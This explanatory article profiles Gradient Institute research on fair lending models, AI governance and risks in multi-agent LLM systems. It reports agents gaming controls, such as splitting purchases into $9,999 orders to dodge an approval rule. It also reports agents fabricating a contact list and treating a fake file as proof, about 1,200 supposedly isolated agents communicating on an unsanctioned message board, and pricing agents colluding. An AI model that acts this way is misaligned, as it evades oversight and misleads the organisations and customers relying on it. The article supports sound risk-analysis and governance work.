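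Many businesses try to prevent discrimination by deleting the protected attribute, and two of the cases show why this often fails. When the team removed sex from the outdated data, the system began to mark down people who visited websites popular with women. The gap between men and women narrowed but did not close. In the last case, removing age and everything related to it caused the bias, because income predicted profitability well for older customers and poorly for younger ones. Restoring age raised overall accuracy from 88 to 90 per cent.

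O'Callaghan and Reid had written about this problem in *Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, a 2019 web page for Gradient Institute that the paper cites. The web page is the earliest known evidence of O'Callaghan's work on fairness.

Fairness measures can miss prejudice that is already in the records they rely on. In the simulation, customer service staff were less willing to give south-east Asian Australians extra time to pay, so these customers had more late payments on record and appeared less profitable than they were. The measures that relied on recorded profitability differed by only 1 per cent between the groups, because the records contained the same prejudice as the predictions. Separation and sufficiency scores for amounts have the same weakness, since they also rely on recorded outcomes.

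The system selected fewer south-east Asian Australians, but it had also done so in the case where income inequality was real. A real company might not know which case it faced. This matters because lowering the threshold made the system less accurate when the inequality was real, but could correct an error in the other case. The simulation is good evidence that these biases can arise and that some remedies can work, but it can't show how common the biases are or how easily a company could diagnose them.

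The paper's main advice is to test a system thoroughly before launch and keep monitoring it afterwards. This includes measuring accuracy for each group separately. In the fourth case, people under 25 made up less than 1 per cent of the training data, so an overall accuracy of 94 per cent hid the lower figure for them. The researchers also recommend comparing a new system with the method it would replace. If the new system is less accurate, the company should have to justify using it.

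### From fair models to AI governance

A fair model can still do harm if nobody in the organisation understands or supervises it. O'Callaghan's next report, *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), dealt with this wider problem and explained how AI disrupts the usual chain of responsibility in a company. He wrote it with Tiberio Caetano, Jenny Davis, Chris Dolman and Kimberlee Weatherall. Gradient Institute published it on 16 March 2022 with partial support from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation.

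In a traditional company, the board sets a strategy, managers turn it into rules, and front-line staff apply the rules to customers. Staff can use their judgement when a rule is unclear or plainly wrong for a particular customer. With AI, developers translate the managers' objectives into mathematics, and a machine learns its own rules from data.

Caetano and colleagues describe two resulting gaps, one in control and one in monitoring. The control gap arises because managers may not be used to stating objectives precisely enough for a machine, and developers may not know the business well enough to notice a mistake. The monitoring gap arises because the learned rules may be unreadable, and an auditor can't ask the system for its reasons as they would ask an employee.

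Their main advice is to decide whether AI is suitable before working out how to use it. The report includes two questionnaires for this purpose, one on suitability and one on possible harms. The authors caution that organisations have an incentive to underestimate risks, which became clear in their discussions with risk and compliance staff. This incentive could also weaken the questionnaires, since an organisation that wants to use AI would be assessing its own plans.

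O'Callaghan's staff page describes him as a co-author of *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (June 2023), a report Gradient Institute prepared for the National AI Centre at CSIRO. The government's ethics principles set broad aims such as fairness, but Gradient Institute's *New guidance to help businesses implement responsible AI* notes that such principles often give little direct help to the people who build or oversee AI systems. The report therefore recommends specific practices, such as impact assessments, in which an organisation works out whom a system could affect, and how, before using it.

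Gradient Institute also worked on *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published on 21 October 2025. O'Callaghan's staff page does not list it among his reports, and any role he had in it is undocumented. The guidance has six essential practices and is a simpler successor to the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which had ten guardrails. According to the department's *The 10 guardrails*, the first includes appointing an overall owner for an organisation's use of AI. Caetano and colleagues had found that this kind of clear responsibility is at risk when machines take over decisions.

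## What does he work on now?

O'Callaghan's most recent work is about AI agents that pass information and tasks to one another. He is the second author of two reports on the subject, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). The Australian Government funded both.

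Gradient Institute describes his job as Head of Technical AI Governance only in general terms. He turns ethical principles into practices that help keep an organisation's AI systems in line with their purpose, and has overseen work to improve such systems. The two reports are the clearest public evidence of what he does, though neither identifies which parts he wrote.

### Why safe agents can be unsafe together

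An LLM agent is a large language model joined to software that lets it plan, act with tools, observe the result and repeat. An agent changes course when its actions don't work, whereas a chatbot answers and waits for the user, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents interacting*. Two or more agents that interact form a multi-agent system. For example, a company might have one agent that registers new employees, another that creates their computer accounts and a third that arranges their pay.

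The 2025 report covers systems in which one organisation controls every agent. It starts from the premise that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". A company can test each agent alone, but those tests won't include everything the other agents will send it. Each agent also has information about only part of the task, so a decision that is reasonable given that information may be wrong for the company.

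Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reached a similar view through its own research. It identified several tendencies in current models and showed how they could cause unexpected failures across a whole system, even when the same tendency is harmless in a single agent.

### Six failure modes

Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes, or specific ways in which a system can fail. They illustrate each with an invented case.

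A cascading reliability failure begins with one agent's mistake. Language models have uneven abilities, so an agent may do a difficult analysis well and then fail at a simple step. At an imaginary manufacturer, the forecasting agent analyses the market correctly but misreads a bar chart, reading 10,500 units as 105,000. The next agent orders materials for 105,000 units, another reorganises the factory, and a fourth books trucks and warehouses. A human colleague would probably have questioned the tenfold jump, but each agent accepts the figure.

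Communication can fail even when every agent is right by its own standards. During a power cut, for example, an agent monitoring the electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. Demand surges and the substation fails again.

Monoculture collapse is a risk when agents run on the same or similar language models and so have the same blind spots. A bank might use five fraud-detection agents adapted from one model. If that model consistently misclassifies a new kind of fraud, all five will miss it, and their agreement will make the transactions look safe.

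A simple illustration, which is not from the report, shows what the bank loses. Three checkers each give the wrong yes-or-no answer 10 per cent of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The majority is therefore wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. But if the checkers always err together, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single checker. Real models are somewhere in between. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which the 2026 report cites, Kim and colleagues evaluated more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

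Conformity bias also produces false agreement, but it develops as the agents talk. At a consulting firm, several agents discuss how to launch a product. The first argues strongly for a social media campaign. The others go along with it, partly because developers train language models to be agreeable, and each agent that agrees adds to the pressure on the rest. None of them properly considers trade shows or business partnerships.

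The fifth failure mode is a deficient theory of mind, where an agent fails to work out what the others know, want or are about to do. For example, a retailer's sales agent predicts that demand for retro game consoles will rise by 300 per cent. The inventory agent places huge orders based on expected demand at the current price, while the pricing agent raises the price by 250 per cent. Customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive.

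Mixed motives cause trouble when agents pursue their separate goals too well. One agent at a retailer has to keep products in stock, and another has to avoid tying up cash in unsold goods. When the stock agent orders more, the cash agent delays the orders, so the stock agent marks everything as critical. The cash agent then requires the chief financial officer's approval for any order above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts.

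These categories overlap, and the authors reorganised them a year later, in the 2026 report. Only cascading and communication failures are still failure modes. Monoculture, conformity bias and mixed motives became risk factors, which make a failure more likely, and weak theory of mind became one explanation for poor communication. The new arrangement is clearer because monoculture, or using one model for every agent, does no harm by itself but becomes dangerous when a company relies on those agents to check each other.

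### Testing a system of agents

Much of the 2025 report is about how to test for these failures, and its central idea is validity. A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure and supports the conclusions people draw from it. Counting the messages that express agreement, for example, would not be a valid test of how well agents coordinate, because the consulting firm's agents would score highly even though they produced a poor plan.

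A test can also be invalid if it omits important cases, its scores don't predict real results, or behaviour in the test doesn't carry over to real work. For example, an agent that is greedy in a simple game may not be greedy in a business negotiation. The paper also discusses what would happen if a company relied on a bad test to justify launching a system.

The summary in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025) wrongly attributes the six failure modes to "a lack of validity". Poor validity makes a company less likely to find out before launch that its agents will fail, but it doesn't cause the failures.

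Because no single test is good enough, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages:

1. Simulate simplified situations to see how the agents interact.
2. Test the system under realistic conditions, isolated from the outside world.
3. Run a small pilot with extra safeguards and human supervision.
4. Launch the full system and keep monitoring it.

Each stage exposes the company to more possible harm, so the company should move on only when the results so far are good and consistent. Even a successful pilot can be misleading, because the extra supervision may hide problems that appear when people supervise less.

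A simulation puts real agents in artificial surroundings. The manufacturer could insert the mistaken figure of 105,000 units and add up the cost of the other agents' responses. The retailer could make each agent predict what the others will do next, then compare the predictions with what happened. Frequent errors would suggest that an agent has a weak theory of mind.

The company has to repeat each simulation because agents can behave differently under identical conditions. It may still miss rare failures. A failure that happens in one run out of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 runs. The paper therefore recommends red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail, for example by adding a faulty agent or cutting off communication.

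They also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor to estimate the rate in real use. With a rate of 2 per cent and a factor of 3, the company would plan for 6 per cent. They advise using a larger factor when the simulation is less trustworthy but give no formula for choosing it, so the estimate is a cautious guess.

The report covers how to identify and analyse risks, but not how to decide whether they are acceptable. It follows ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that treats this decision as a separate stage, called evaluation. The decision depends on what the system does, whom it could harm and how much risk the organisation will accept. A 1 per cent error rate might be tolerable in an agent that sorts internal emails but not in one that makes payments. This is a good reason not to set a universal limit, but the report, like the 2022 questionnaires,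 leaves the hardest decision to companies that may want to go ahead.

### When agents meet other organisations' agents

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the second report on 10 August 2026 as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute, a government body. Dustin Venini joined Alistair Reid, O'Callaghan, Liam Carroll and Tiberio Caetano, who had written the first report. The five extended the analysis to agents that belong to different organisations, and divided systems into three tiers according to the rules all the agents share.

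Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. In the report's example, a contractor asks a company's chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose, without a departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps as if the traveller were an executive at head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Because the company controls both agents, it can prevent this without anyone else's permission by making them exchange a form with required fields, so that the booking agent has to stop and ask when one is empty.

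Federated governance applies when several organisations' agents interact under shared rules, such as those of an online marketplace. For example, a company might authorise its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then correct the limit to $10,000. If the agent checked the limit only at the start of several days of negotiation, it could agree to a price above the new limit. The company can guard against this by requiring the agent to get confirmation before closing the deal, but once the seller has accepted, the company can't cancel on its own. It then has to use the marketplace's dispute process, and only the marketplace can give every buyer a cooling-off period.

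In open environments, agents deal with strangers and no central authority sets the rules. An agent might check a possible supplier's reputation and find many good reviews, all written under false identities that the supplier's agent created. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. An organisation can protect itself by treating every unknown agent as untrustworthy and limiting what its own agent may spend or agree to. But it can't repair the reputation system alone, because that would take a shared identity service that links each agent to a verified person or organisation. The authors suggest that a standards body could build one with government funding, but none has taken on the task.

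The problem may already have occurred on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents there to about 17,000 human owners, an average of almost 90 each. Reid and colleagues treat this as some evidence of false identities, although a person can also run many agents honestly.

An organisation's tier depends on where it uses its agents, not on how capable they are, and an organisation can misjudge its tier. For example, a company may design a customer service agent to talk to people and assume that it controls the whole system. If a customer sends an agent to make the enquiry, the company has a multi-agent system that it never tested and only partly controls.

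For each failure, the report lists safeguards and who could apply them, but it doesn't prescribe any or recommend policy. It is most useful for showing a company which safeguards are outside its control, and less useful to a government deciding which of the remaining gaps to fill first.

### How strong is the evidence?

Both reports bring together other people's research and include no experiments by their authors. The second also draws on consultations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. For the second report, the authors used AI tools to search and summarise the literature, and they say they verified the report's claims themselves.

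Experiments provide good evidence for some of the failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues found that roughly one in three failures came from poor coordination between agents. Piatti and colleagues (2024) gave groups of language models a renewable resource to share, such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

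There is much less evidence from real workplaces. The authors said in 2025 that there was little data on real failures, partly because companies want to protect their reputations, and they still considered it scarce in 2026. Their consultations also suggest that systems like those in the 2025 examples are uncommon. Many organisations had several agents by mid-2026, but outside software development they rarely connected them on purpose.

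The best real case in the 2026 report comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, an OpenAI agent invented a list of 93 contacts. An Anthropic agent looking for the list created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. This supports the warning about cascading errors. It also shows the limits of using different models, a common remedy, because the error spread between agents that ran on different companies' models.

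The 2025 report emphasised unreliability more than deception, on the grounds that most risks to organisations at the time came from models that were not capable enough rather than from models that were good at manipulation. In August 2026, however, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. A single company ran all of them, as in the systems the 2025 report covers. Unreliability alone therefore no longer seems to adequately explain the risks within one organisation, although the incident doesn't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary offices, where the earlier reasoning may still hold.

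The 2026 report, which came out shortly before METR's findings, already presents good governance of agents as necessary for meaningful human control and gives much more space than before to agents with conflicting interests. For example, rival sellers' pricing agents might all settle on high prices without exchanging a message. In the real case it cites, which involved older software, Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in German petrol markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted algorithmic pricing. LLM agents have done something similar only in simulations.

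### Who has taken up the work?

The clearest sign of the first report's influence is that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned a second. The department's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) describes the new framework as "world-first", but this is the judgement of the body that paid for it. *When AI agents interact*, the Australian AI Safety Institute's summary of the second report for organisations, repeats the premise of the 2025 report almost word for word.

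The 2025 report has attracted some interest outside government. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains it and quotes its premise in *When your AI system has a crew of agents on board*. That shows lawyers consider the report worth reading, though a company changing its systems because of it would be stronger evidence of interest.

According to Reid and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, also concludes that interactions between agents create further risks. This agreement supports their argument, but whether the international report drew on their work is unconfirmed.

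It is also unclear whether O'Callaghan has given public talks about AI agents. The Australian AI Safety Forum, held at the University of Sydney on 7–8 July 2026, had 79 speakers. Gradient Institute's *Research & Publications* links to videos of the event but does not name the speakers.
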